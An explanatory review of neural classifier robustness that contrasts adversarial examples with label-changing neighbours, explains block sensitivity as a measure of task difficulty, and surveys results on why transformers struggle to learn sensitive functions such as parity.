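# Label-changing neighbours and adversarial examples: two tests of a neural classifier's robustness

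## What can happen when an input changes slightly

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. For example, it might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. Training adjusts these weights using examples already labelled with the right answer. The trained model then classifies inputs that nobody has labelled.

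Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change slightly. Researchers have mostly tested it with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. The best-known are photographs with added noise too faint for a person to notice. A small alteration can also change the correct answer, in which case the altered input is called a label-changing neighbour. A model that was right about the original input fails on this neighbour if it gives the same answer again.

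### The four outcomes

Suppose a classifier decides whether a shop's message to a customer says that the shop has approved a refund. Its two possible answers are "approved" and "not approved". One message reads "We have approved your refund."

The true label of an input x, written O(x), is the right answer for it. O is the oracle, an imagined authority that is never wrong about the task. In practice, careful human readers serve as the oracle. The model output, f(x), is the answer the model gives. A neighbour of x is an input x′ that differs from it by a small change, such as a word, a number or a few pixels. The data distribution describes how probable each input is in the task. Among messages from shops, for example, "We have approved your refund" is much more probable than a line of Homer.

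Replacing the word "approved" with "granted", or misspelling it as "aproved", keeps the true label the same, but replacing it with "denied" changes the label. Whether or not the true label changes, the model's output may change or stay the same, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Model output stays the same | Model output changes |
|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same ("approved" → "granted" or "aproved") | Right | **Failure: oversensitivity** |
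| True label changes ("approved" → "denied") | **Failure: undersensitivity** | Right |

Suppose the model classifies the starting message x correctly, so f(x) = O(x). Oversensitivity means that O(x′) = O(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x). Undersensitivity means that O(x′) ≠ O(x) but f(x′) = f(x). In both cases f(x′) ≠ O(x′), so the model misclassifies the neighbour x′.

A single model can fail in both ways on the same input. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, show this with BERT, a language model they trained to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. One pair asked for the difference between analog and digital systems in slightly different words, and the model called it a duplicate with 92.2% confidence. When "digital" became "digitized" in one of the questions, the model switched to "non-duplicate" with 92.3% confidence. When "difference" became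 "sameness", which reverses the question, the model still answered "duplicate", and its confidence rose to 97.6%.

The table assumes that the model classifies the original input correctly and that there are only two categories. If a refund classifier already labels "We have approved your refund" as a refusal, giving the same output when "granted" replaces "approved" just repeats the mistake. If the classifier has a third category, "under review", it could respond to "denied" in place of "approved" by changing its output from "approved" to "under review". The output should change in this case, but the new output is still wrong, and neither name in the table fits that error.

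Some edits also leave an input with no true label. If an edit removes enough letters from the message, no reader can tell whether the shop has approved anything. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the oracle an extra answer, a "garbage class", for inputs that people cannot label. Its definition of undersensitivity excludes these inputs by requiring the neighbour to have a new true label other than the garbage class.

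Their definition of the other failure requires a correctly classified starting input, a changed output and a change to the input no larger than some limit ε. It assumes that every change within the limit leaves the true label the same, and nobody checks this case by case. Where the assumption is false, a model that correctly answers "not approved" to the "denied" message counts as having been fooled. Chen and colleagues make the unchanged true label an explicit condition, which is safer in principle, though someone still has to verify it. They point out that swapping a word for its synonym can alter the meaning ("race" and "competition" are synonyms, but not in "the human race"). An antonym can also leave the true label unchanged if the word it replaces has no bearing on the question. Whether a change preserves the label therefore depends on the particular input and task, and the type of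 edit is only a guide.

### A defect of models and a property of tasks

Any one of several small edits to the refund message would reverse its true label. "Approved" can become "denied", "have" can become "haven't", or "refund" can become "exchange", and a shop might well send any of the resulting messages. In a longer message, such as "Good news! We have approved your refund, and the money will reach your account on Friday," changing only "approved" to "denied" produces a contradiction that no shop would write. The rest of the message also implies that the refund was approved, so a plausible reversal has to rewrite most of it.

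In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) use block sensitivity to measure how hard a task is. They distinguish high sensitivity from the existence of adversarial examples. A task is highly sensitive when its inputs have many neighbours that belong to the data distribution and have a different true label. The existence of adversarial examples, they write, typically means that natural inputs have some neighbours, possibly outside the data distribution, on which the model's output changes although the true label does not.

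An adversarial example is evidence of a defect in a particular model, and another model may classify the same input correctly. Task sensitivity depends on O and the data distribution, not on any model. The two are therefore not opposites, even though the true label changes only in the second.

A refund classifier that outputs the true label on every input has no adversarial examples, but the task is exactly as sensitive as before. A bad model can have adversarial examples even when the task's sensitivity is low. For example, it may misclassify a message because of a misspelling, even though the writer says the same thing three times.

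Undersensitivity, a model's failure to respond to a change that matters, is the defect that corresponds to high task sensitivity. A task with many label-changing neighbours gives a model many chances to fail this way, but the number of neighbours is a property of the task, and the model may classify all of them correctly. An extreme case of undersensitivity is a program that answers "approved" to every message. No misspelling, synonym or noise changes its answer, so it is flawless by the usual test for adversarial examples, even though it gets every "denied" message wrong.

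For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts rewrite test items slightly so that the right answer usually changed. They called adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of these items. "Opposite" is a fair description of the edits testers make when building the two kinds of test.

### Plausible and implausible neighbours

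Whether a neighbour is plausible and whether its true label has changed are separate questions, and all four combinations occur. The 2021 distinction places adversarial examples "possibly outside" the data distribution and sensitivity "within" it, so a reader could easily conclude that label-preserving neighbours are implausible and label-changing ones ordinary.

| | Plausible message from a shop | Implausible message from a shop |
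|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same | "We have granted your refund." | "We have approved your refund", with the Latin "a" replaced by the identical-looking Cyrillic letter |
| True label changes | "We have denied your refund." | "We have spurned your refund." |

Hahn and colleagues kept to plausible neighbours because they wanted to know how hard it is to learn to do a task well on average, and inputs that rarely occur have little effect on an average. In their example, a review praises "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". Replacing "gorgeous" with "boring" would give a sentence that few reviewers would write, so it should count for little. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can send the Cyrillic letter whether or not any shop would. Tramèr and colleagues therefore require a robust model to agree with the oracle on rare and unnatural inputs too, provided that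 people can label them.

Image researchers have argued over where adversarial examples lie. They often picture natural images as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel patterns. One early hypothesis was that adversarial examples lie just off that surface, where a model has had no training data. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) tested this on an artificial task in which every input lies on one of two spheres of different sizes and the model has to tell which. The paper found errors even when it moved an input only along its own sphere, which preserves the input's true label and keeps it within the data distribution.

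This is less certain for real images, because nobody knows the true manifold and researchers have to approximate it with another model. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks along an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks off it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) points out that moving along the manifold can change an input's true label, which applies directly to the table above. The paper therefore counts an altered input as a valid adversarial example only if the original category is still the most probable one for it, which has to be established separately.

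For text, there is more direct evidence that ordinary label-preserving neighbours cause errors. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making small changes to text, picked edits that a real user could make by accident. It applied them to the wording of multiple-choice science questions and left the answer options unchanged. A separate language model judged each altered question equivalent in meaning to the original, yet the models being tested still switched from the right option to a wrong one. Because the judge was itself a model, it may have misjudged individual questions.

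The same work shows why it is necessary to look at pairs of inputs as well as overall accuracy. When the edit swapped in easily confused words, the accuracy of each model tested hardly changed, but around fifty of its answers did. Some right answers became wrong, and about as many wrong ones became right by luck.

### One error under two descriptions

Suppose that the refund classifier reads "We have denied your refund" and answers "approved". It is plainly wrong. Is it oversensitive or undersensitive?

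A model might correctly classify "We have approved your refund" but give the same label to "We have denied your refund". Changing "approved" to "denied" changes the true label but not the output, so the error is undersensitivity. If the model also classifies "We have refused your refund" correctly, the same error is oversensitivity relative to that message, because changing "refused" to "denied" changes the output but not the true label.

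Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made this observation in general form in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Let x\* be the misclassified input. If the change can be any size, one can reach x\* from an input x₁ that has the same true label but a different output, or from an input x₂ that has the same output but a different true label. The two failures differ in the input chosen for comparison.

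Without a limit on the size of the change, nearly every error counts as both oversensitivity and undersensitivity, because any correctly classified message about a refusal can serve as x₁ and any correctly classified approval as x₂, however little they resemble x\*. Tramèr and colleagues saw that this makes the search for undersensitivity trivial. To "attack" an image of the digit 8, one need only find an image of a different digit in the data that the model mistakes for an 8. They therefore restrict both failures to changes within the limit ε. An error then counts as undersensitivity only if a suitable starting input lies within ε of it. If ε is too small for any allowed change to alter a true label, only oversensitivity is possible.

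The names therefore describe a pair of inputs, and a rate of either failure means little unless we know which starting inputs the testers used and how large a change they allowed. The names are still useful when a tester starts with a real message and edits it, because the starting point is then fixed and one name points to a model that reacts to spelling, while the other points to a model that overlooks the verb.

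The choice of comparison can be confusing, because the same error can accurately be called oversensitivity or its opposite. In an influential early paper on text, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of a paragraph and then asked a question about the paragraph. In their opening example, the right answer is the quarterback John Elway with or without the extra sentence, but a model that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean, a name from the distractor. This is oversensitivity if we compare the paragraph before and after the addition, because the model's answer changed when the right answer didn't. Jia and Liang called it "overstability" because they compared the distractor with a sentence that would answer the question. The distractor resembles such a sentence, with a few details altered so that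 it no longer answers the question, but the model treated it as though it did.

### Names for the same things

Research groups have named the two failures independently, and the terms overlap badly. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, chose perhaps the plainest labels, which sort edits by how a model should respond. Replacing "bought a bike" with "purchased a bicycle" is a "Should-Not-Change" edit, and replacing "install" with "uninstall" is "Should-Change". Chen and colleagues complained of the confusion and proposed the terms "fickle" and "obstinate".

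| Work | Oversensitivity | Undersensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | oversensitivity | overstability |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | perturbation-based adversarial example | invariance-based adversarial example; excessive invariance |
| Niu and Bansal | over-sensitivity | over-stability |
| Tramèr and colleagues | sensitivity adversarial example | invariance adversarial example |
| Chen and colleagues | fickle adversarial example | obstinate adversarial example |

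As the table shows, several of these works count both failures as adversarial examples. In its broadest sense, the term covers any input designed to produce a wrong output. Most of the literature uses it more narrowly, for an altered input that changes the output but not the true label, and that is what the unqualified term means here.

"Over-robustness" is a newer term. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, apply it to language models that still solve a familiar programming problem after most of the problem's text has been removed. This is close to undersensitivity, but undersensitivity requires the changed input to have a new right answer, and a prompt missing most of its words may have no definite right answer.

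"Prompt sensitivity", a common term in work on large language models, is unrelated to task sensitivity. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's output depends on the exact wording of the prompt. The paper compares prompts that mean the same thing, measuring the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives to a particular next word under two such prompts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise refers to "semantically irrelevant changes", and finds instability inside models even where the final output holds steady. Both papers are about oversensitivity or its early signs. A low score for prompt sensitivity is good but not sufficient, because a model that ignored its prompt altogether would have the lowest possible score.

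Security researchers also use the term "label flipping", which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes as an attack on training data in which an adversary supplies training examples with incorrect or altered labels. For example, an adversary could add "We have denied your refund" to the refund classifier's training set with the label "approved". The message's correct label is still "not approved", but the recorded label is wrong. With a label-changing neighbour, the message itself has been edited, and "not approved" is the correct label for the edited message.

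## Counting the neighbours whose true label changes

Hahn and colleagues measure the difficulty of language tasks with block sensitivity, which extends an older quantity from theoretical computer science. That quantity is defined for Boolean functions, which take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and return a single bit. A string of n bits has n nearest neighbours, one for each bit that could flip, so we can list them all and count those that change the function's output. Sentences have no such list of neighbours, so most of the work in extending the idea to language is deciding which neighbours to count.

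### Flipping one bit

The sensitivity of a Boolean function f at a string x, written s(f, x), is the number of positions in x where flipping the bit changes the value of f. The average sensitivity of f is the mean of s(f, x) over all 2ⁿ strings of length n.

Parity and majority are the standard examples. Parity is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Majority is 1 if more than half of the bits are ones.

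| Input x | Parity | s(parity, x) | Majority | s(majority, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 011 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 101 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 3 | | 1.5 |

Flipping any bit adds or removes a one, so it always changes parity, and no function of three bits can be more sensitive. Majority can change only when the bits split two to one. Flipping one bit of 000 still leaves two zeros, so the majority stays the same. In 001, flipping either zero changes the majority, but flipping the last bit does not.

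Parity of n bits has an average sensitivity of n, while the average for majority grows only in proportion to √n, because most long strings have a majority that one flip cannot overturn. A third function, usually called FIRST, returns the first bit, so its sensitivity is 1 at every string of any length.

The definition applies to both tasks and models. When f is the oracle O, s(O, x) counts the neighbours of x whose true label differs from that of x, and when f is a model, s(f, x) counts the neighbours on which the model's output changes.

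If a model's average sensitivity is lower than the task's, there must be neighbouring strings that have different true labels but get the same output from the model. With only two labels, the model is right about exactly one string in each such pair, and the change from that string to the other is a case of undersensitivity. For example, a model that has learned majority when the task is parity answers 000 correctly but wrongly gives the same answer to 100, 010 and 001. Equal averages do not rule out errors, because the model may be responding to the wrong bits.

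### From bits to words

Unlike a bit, which has one alternative, a word has thousands, most of which would produce a sentence that nobody would write. Changing one word may also not be enough to change the meaning, because words work together in phrases. Hahn and colleagues deal with the first difficulty by replacing the count with a variance.

They let f return a number between −1 and 1, such as −1 for a film review that is certainly unfavourable and 1 for one that is certainly favourable. They choose a set P of positions in the text x, keep every word outside P, and fill the positions in P with words drawn from the data distribution. The subset sensitivity is the variance of f over the resulting texts:

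s(f, x, P) = Var( f(X) | X agrees with x outside P )

The variance is 0 if every plausible replacement gets the same score, and reaches its maximum of 1 if half score −1 and half score 1. For a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the variance is 1 if flipping the bit changes the label and 0 otherwise, so the variances for all positions add up to the original count.

One of the paper's examples is the favourable review "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", with P containing only the word "funny". A language model proposed ten replacements for it, and a sentiment classifier scored each resulting sentence.

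| Word in place of "funny" | Times drawn | Score |
|---|---|---|
| bleak | 1 | −1 |
| small | 1 | −1 |
| accurate | 2 | −0.2 |
| sexy | 1 | 0.13 |
| true | 1 | 0.5 |
| beautiful | 1 | 0.9 |
| funny | 2 | 1 |
| honest | 1 | 1 |

The ten scores have a mean of 0.213, and their squares have a mean of 0.616, so the variance is 0.616 − 0.213² = 0.57. The paper reports 0.58. The calculation gives that value if the score for "sexy" is −0.13, so the printed table has probably lost a minus sign.

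In the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", however, the other adjectives led the language model to replace "gorgeous" with words such as "brilliant", "charming" and "stylish". Every resulting sentence scored 1, so the subset sensitivity was 0.0.

Replacing a whole phrase can still reverse this review, as in "a farce of ideas squanders this movie". Block sensitivity takes this into account. It divides all the positions in the text into disjoint sets P₁, …, Pₘ, adds up their subset sensitivities, and uses whichever division gives the largest total:

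bs(f, x) = max [ s(f, x, P₁) + … + s(f, x, Pₘ) ]

The sets cannot overlap, so no word is counted twice. Block sensitivity is never lower than the total for single words, because dividing the text into single words is one of the options. The "gorgeous" review has an estimated block sensitivity of 0.93, all of it from one phrase. The "painfully funny" review has 1.88, because three separate changes can each reverse its label: "*Not a* funny *story, just* bad behavior", "a painfully *bleak* ode to bad behavior" and "a painfully funny ode to bad *movies*". The 0.58 given above is for only one word of this sentence.

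Rare reversals add little to block sensitivity because it uses a variance. If a share q of the plausible replacements turns a score of 1 into −1, the variance is 4q(1 − q). Suppose shops almost always approve refunds, and only one in a hundred plausible ways of filling the gap in "We have ___ your refund" makes the message a refusal. The gap then adds only about 0.04 to the sensitivity, even though a model that misses the refusal makes a serious mistake. Block sensitivity measures how much label-changing variation a task ordinarily contains, so it is a poor guide to how serious it is to miss a particular change.

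### A ceiling for models that average

Many older text classifiers look at one word or a short run of words at a time, average the results, and compute an answer from the average. Hahn and colleagues proved that such a model can have only limited block sensitivity. Their Proposition 1 covers any model of the form

f(x) = h( average of the vectors v₁, v₂, … )

where each vector vᵢ depends only on a window of k neighbouring words. The function h turns the average vector into a score. The bound uses three quantities:

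- k is the number of words in a window.
- C is the greatest length that any of the vectors can have.
- L is the steepness of h. If the average vector moves by a distance δ, the score changes by at most Lδ. (Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz.)

The proposition states that, for every text x of any length,

bs(f, x) ≤ 2L²C²k²

To prove this, take any division of an n-word text into disjoint sets and let |P| be the number of words in one set P. Each word lies in at most k windows, so rewriting the words in P changes at most k|P| of the vectors. Each vector contributes at most C/n to the length of the average, so replacing one moves the average by at most 2C/n. Rewriting P therefore moves the average by at most 2Ck|P|/n and the score by at most L times that distance.

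The variance of a score is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws. The subset sensitivity of P is therefore at most ½(2LCk|P|/n)², which equals 2L²C²k²|P|²/n². The sizes of all the sets add up to n, so their squares add up to at most n², and the subset sensitivities add up to at most 2L²C²k².

The bound does not depend on the text's length, n. Parity of n bits has a block sensitivity of n, so no averaging model with fixed weights can compute parity at every length. At any one length, however, the bound may be too high to rule parity out, because larger weights increase L or C.

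If each set contains only one word, the squares in the proof add up to n instead of n², and the ceiling falls to 2L²C²k²/n. An averaging classifier with fixed weights must therefore respond less to single-word changes, such as "approved" to "denied", as messages grow longer.

The proposition covers classifiers that average word vectors (k = 1), convolutional networks that average over the text, and linear models that count short phrases. It does not cover recurrent networks or transformers, the architecture used in BERT and today's large language models.

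### Estimates for 15 language tasks

A sentence has too many plausible neighbours to list, let alone have people label, so Hahn and colleagues used neural networks to propose neighbours and label them. XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, proposed ten replacements for each set of positions. For most tasks, the team then labelled the results with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer that they had trained further on the task. For the syntax tasks, they used a grammatical parser and the language model GPT-2.

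The team estimated the sensitivity of at least 150 inputs per task. A text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) has 2ⁿ possible sets of positions, which is too many to try unless the text is short, so the team tried only runs of up to eight adjacent tokens and combinations of larger blocks, each a seventh of the text. This can only underestimate block sensitivity. On 20 short film reviews for which the team could try every set, the restricted search gave an average of 1.35 instead of 1.59, but it ranked the reviews in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.95.

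Classifying the sentiment of reviews had low sensitivity, with most inputs scoring below 3. Deciding whether a sentence is subjective was similar, and so was deciding whether two Quora questions are duplicates. The three highest averages belonged to tasks whose designers meant them to require reasoning:

- RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) asks whether one passage implies a given statement.
- MRPC (the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) asks whether two sentences mean the same.
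- WSC (the Winograd Schema Challenge) asks what a pronoun refers to.

An example from RTE shows where the sensitivity comes from. The passage reports that Sculley and other Apple executives attacked Steve Jobs, who resigned from the company a few weeks later. It implies the statement "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". The models found five separate places where a change could break this implication. In the passage, the person attacked could become Chris Cook, or the executives could no longer be identified as Apple's. In the statement, Jobs could have worked for Google, returned to Apple, or worked there "later". A single change is less likely to alter the label of a film review, because a review tends to repeat its verdict.

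Sensitivity also varied within a task. The film reviews had human sentiment labels for each phrase as well as for the whole sentence. Reviews that mixed favourable and unfavourable phrases had higher sensitivity. After allowing for this mixture, the length of the review made no difference.

To test whether sensitivity predicts difficulty, the team compared each task's sensitivity with the performance of three kinds of model. They measured performance as error reduction, the share of mistakes a model avoids compared with always giving the most common answer. They also repeated the estimates with a second gap-filling model, u-PMLM. The table gives the correlation between a task's average block sensitivity and each model's error reduction.

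| Model | Neighbours from XLNet | Neighbours from u-PMLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.71 | −0.66 |
| BiLSTM, a recurrent network without pretraining | −0.82 | −0.76 |
| RoBERTa | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The two simpler models did worse on more sensitive tasks, while RoBERTa's performance was unrelated to sensitivity. Hahn and colleagues conjecture that RoBERTa had already learned the sensitive operations that language requires from pretraining on large amounts of text. It would then need only a simple classifier on top to learn a particular task.

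On film reviews, RoBERTa made more mistakes at high sensitivity than at low sensitivity, though it did better than the simpler models at high sensitivity. Part of this pattern may come from the method, which uses RoBERTa to label the neighbours. If RoBERTa classifies a review with low confidence, it is likely to label some neighbours differently and is also more likely to get the review itself wrong.

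### Checking the labels with people

Using a model as the labeller can inflate the sensitivity estimate. If RoBERTa changes its output on neighbours whose true label is the same, the task will look more sensitive than it is. RTE might then appear more sensitive than film reviews only because RoBERTa makes more of these errors on RTE. The risk is greatest where the gap-filling model produces odd sentences, unlike anything in RoBERTa's training data.

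Hahn and colleagues tested this with two human studies. The first used 60 film reviews and 30 RTE items. For each text, the researchers took the sets of positions that gave the maximum in the definition of block sensitivity, with six replacements for each set. Two or three people labelled every altered text and could answer that it made no sense. They gave that answer for 12% of the RTE texts and 18% of the reviews, or 11% of the reviews when the team had first trained XLNet on film reviews.

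The researchers then recalculated block sensitivity with the average human label in place of RoBERTa's output. The human and automatic values correlated at 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for RTE. RTE was still clearly the more sensitive task, so RoBERTa's brittleness cannot explain the difference.

However, the human values for RTE were lower than the automatic ones, so some of RTE's estimated sensitivity may have been RoBERTa's oversensitivity. RoBERTa matched the most common human label on 72% of the altered RTE texts, while individual annotators matched it on 79%. Averaging may also explain some of the gap between the human and automatic values, because when annotators disagree, their average label lies near the middle of the scale, which reduces the variance. The correlations therefore support the ranking of inputs and tasks better than they support the exact values.

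In the first study, people judged only the changes that the models had chosen. In the second, 30 people found the changes themselves. They rewrote film reviews or RTE passages to flip the label, then looked for other places where a change would flip it, without reusing words they had already changed. They received a bonus for each extra place they found. They found more places in inputs with higher estimated sensitivity, and more in RTE than in film reviews, even though in RTE they could edit only the passage and not the statement. Text length did not predict how many they found. Their totals do not measure block sensitivity exactly, because an unlikely change counted as much as a likely one.

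The labelling model can also be undersensitive, which makes a demanding task look easy. When the team used the BiLSTM to label RTE, where its accuracy was no better than chance, the estimated sensitivity was about 0.5 for every input. Comparing the model's labels with human ones is again the way to detect this error.

### Which functions networks learn

Neural networks learn low-sensitivity functions more easily, and researchers have studied this mostly with bit strings, where they know the true function exactly. Hahn and colleagues tested the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads its input one symbol at a time. An LSTM can in principle compute parity or any other high-sensitivity function. But untrained LSTMs with random weights computed functions of seven bits that were consistently less sensitive than randomly chosen Boolean functions, whose block sensitivity clusters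 around 4.5.

The team also trained LSTMs on functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits with chosen sensitivities. The networks learned the least sensitive functions perfectly and in fewer steps, but did little better than chance on the most sensitive ones even after 100,000 steps. Training drew on all possible strings, so the networks failed to fit those functions at all, which is easier than generalising to unseen strings.

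In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found a stronger tendency of the same kind in transformers. They trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. About a trillion such strings exist, so very many functions fit the training data equally well, and the one a network learns shows its bias. Both kinds of network learned more sensitive functions as training went on, but the transformers finished with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. Sensitivity also rose during training on two collections of film reviews.

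This bias helps when the true function depends on only a few bits. With 10% noise in the training labels, transformers still learned such functions almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the noise and generalised badly. On full parity, which depends on every bit, transformers do worse than recurrent networks.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difficulty to the way a transformer's attention mechanism combines information, by taking weighted averages over positions in the input. In an even average over n positions, one bit contributes about 1/n, so the effect of flipping it fades as the input grows. Layer normalisation, a later step, can restore the effect. It divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which greatly magnifies small differences when that standard deviation is close to zero.

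They proved that a transformer needs large weights or strong magnification to compute a sensitive function of long strings:

C · E[B²] ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

Here B is the total magnification from layer normalisation, and E[B²] is the average of B² over all strings. C is a constant that increases with the size of the weights, as(f) is the average sensitivity, and H is the number of attention heads (averages that a layer computes in parallel). For parity, as(f) = n, so the right-hand side grows with n. For majority, as(f) is about √n, and the bound requires no growth.

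Dividing by a number close to zero magnifies small differences, but a slight change to the weights moves the divisor away from zero and removes most of the sensitivity. For a transformer that outputs −1 or 1 and is wide compared with its number of layers, Hahn and Rofin proved that even a tiny random change to the weights alters the output on long inputs by an average squared amount of at least about as(f)/n. This lower bound is 1 for parity, while for majority and FIRST it approaches 0 as the strings get longer.

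A transformer that computes parity therefore stops doing so when its weights change slightly. Training adjusts weights in small steps to reduce errors, so such an isolated solution is hard to reach and hard to extend to longer strings. The proof covers only the solutions and does not establish how training behaves before reaching them.

Experiments agreed with the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and then changed the weights slightly. This harmed performance on parity more as the strings got longer, while the harm for majority and FIRST was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly increased with length. They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, and used them to label the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the gap was largest with the fewest training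 examples. The argument about neighbouring pairs implies that these transformers were undersensitive on some inputs.

The difficulty goes away if the transformer can write down intermediate results. To find the parity of a long string, it can record the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each result depends only on the previous one and one more bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays low however long the string is. Such solutions remained stable in experiments with strings of around 300 bits. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so limits on computing an answer in one pass do not apply to them.

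### What transformers can compute

A function may be hard to learn even though some setting of the weights computes it. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, settled how many layers a transformer needs to compute parity. In a one-layer transformer, every number an attention head passes to the final answer is a ratio of two weighted sums of the input bits, and the answer depends on a fixed number of these sums, however long the input. The paper proves that any such function of n bits has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n. Parity has an average sensitivity of n, so a one-layer transformer cannot compute it for long inputs.

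A transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity, and earlier work had constructed two-layer examples. Those constructions relied on impractical features, such as position codes that depend on the total length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that avoids these features. It uses no layer normalisation, but its position codes grow with the position, and Hahn and Rofin's bound limits sensitivity only while such quantities stay bounded. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show whether training would find them.

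Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how common such weights are. They counted the strings at which a function has sensitivity zero, meaning that no single flip changes its value. They proved that a transformer with random weights, with probability 1, has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2M) − 5)

such strings of length N once N is large enough, where D is the width of the transformer's internal vectors and M is its number of layers. Parity has no strings of sensitivity zero. Neither does FIRST, because flipping the first bit always changes its value. Almost every transformer therefore fails on both functions when the strings are long enough, if a correct answer must also clear a fixed margin of confidence.

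This is a real bias, because Boolean functions in general do not share it. A Boolean function chosen at random has only about a 63% probability of having a string of sensitivity zero. The majority function has exponentially many such strings, so the theorem does not rule it out. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights computing majority fill a region of positive volume.

The strings may have to be very long before the guarantee applies. For LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model with 32 layers and vectors of width 4,096, the exponent would be about 59. N⁵⁹ is greater than the total number of strings of length N until N reaches roughly 535, so the guarantee cannot begin before then and may begin much later. In the team's experiments, transformers reliably learned FIRST at moderate lengths but failed on parity.

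The theorem also assumes layer normalisation without the small constant that software normally adds to prevent division by zero. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with that constant, any transformer with fixed weights eventually fails as inputs get longer on every non-constant function, including majority, which transformers learn easily in practice. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the limit to how transformers behave at the lengths people use.

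### Low sensitivity in trained models

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, tested trained models on photographs and text. For photographs, they added random noise to one patch of an image at a time and recorded how often the model's output changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, two transformers changed their output in 0.50% and 0.14% of cases. Two convolutional networks with similar accuracy on the training images changed theirs in 8.3% and 36.7% of cases.

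The transformers were also more accurate on almost every kind of corrupted photograph, including those with blur and simulated weather. When the researchers trained a transformer to be even less sensitive to noise, it became more robust, particularly to noise and blur. Its output also changed less when its weights were slightly altered, which fits the link that Hahn and Rofin found between sensitivity and fragile solutions.

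Noise on one patch seldom changes what a photograph shows, so this experiment measures oversensitivity. The score is an average over random noise, so an attacker who searches for the worst possible change may still find adversarial examples.

The text experiments also added noise to the numbers that represent a word. On MRPC, an LSTM changed its output in 15% of cases and a RoBERTa-style transformer without pretraining in 0.2%. These results are compatible with the estimates of Hahn and colleagues, in which MRPC is one of the three tasks with the highest block sensitivity, because the two methods change the input differently. Block sensitivity replaces words with other plausible words, many of which change the true label. Vasudeva and colleagues normalised the numbers for each word to a variance of about 1 and then added noise with a variance of 15, which is closer to erasing the word than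 to replacing it.

A bias towards low sensitivity is a reason to expect undersensitivity when a task has many label-changing neighbours and a simpler function also fits the training data. The proofs don't show how often this happens in language models, because they treat all bit strings as equally likely, whereas language is highly redundant and pretrained models have been trained on a great deal of it. RoBERTa's results across the 15 tasks show that pretraining can overcome much of the difficulty that sensitivity causes for simpler models.

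A model can also misclassify label-changing neighbours when an input has few of them. FIRST has a sensitivity of only 1, but a model that ignores the first bit misses every label-changing neighbour. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses the path-star task, in which a single target token in the query determines the whole output. The Quora task has low estimated sensitivity, yet BERT classified two questions as duplicates after "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them.

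Noisy training data may make the problem worse. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bit strings, flipping some bits at random after assigning the labels. They then tested the transformers on clean strings. When the input is unreliable, the best prediction often depends less on individual bits than the true function does. For example, if the true function is 1 for only a few strings and the noise is heavy, the best prediction is always 0.

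The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but usually failed to learn the true function when it was a random function of a few bits. To separate the effect of the transformers' bias from that of the noise, Peters and colleagues built a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one were almost equally accurate on noisy data. The transformers learned the less sensitive function. Rewarding sensitivity during training let them learn the true one, but only when the reward had just the right strength. LSTMs also failed to learn the true function, because they memorised the training data.

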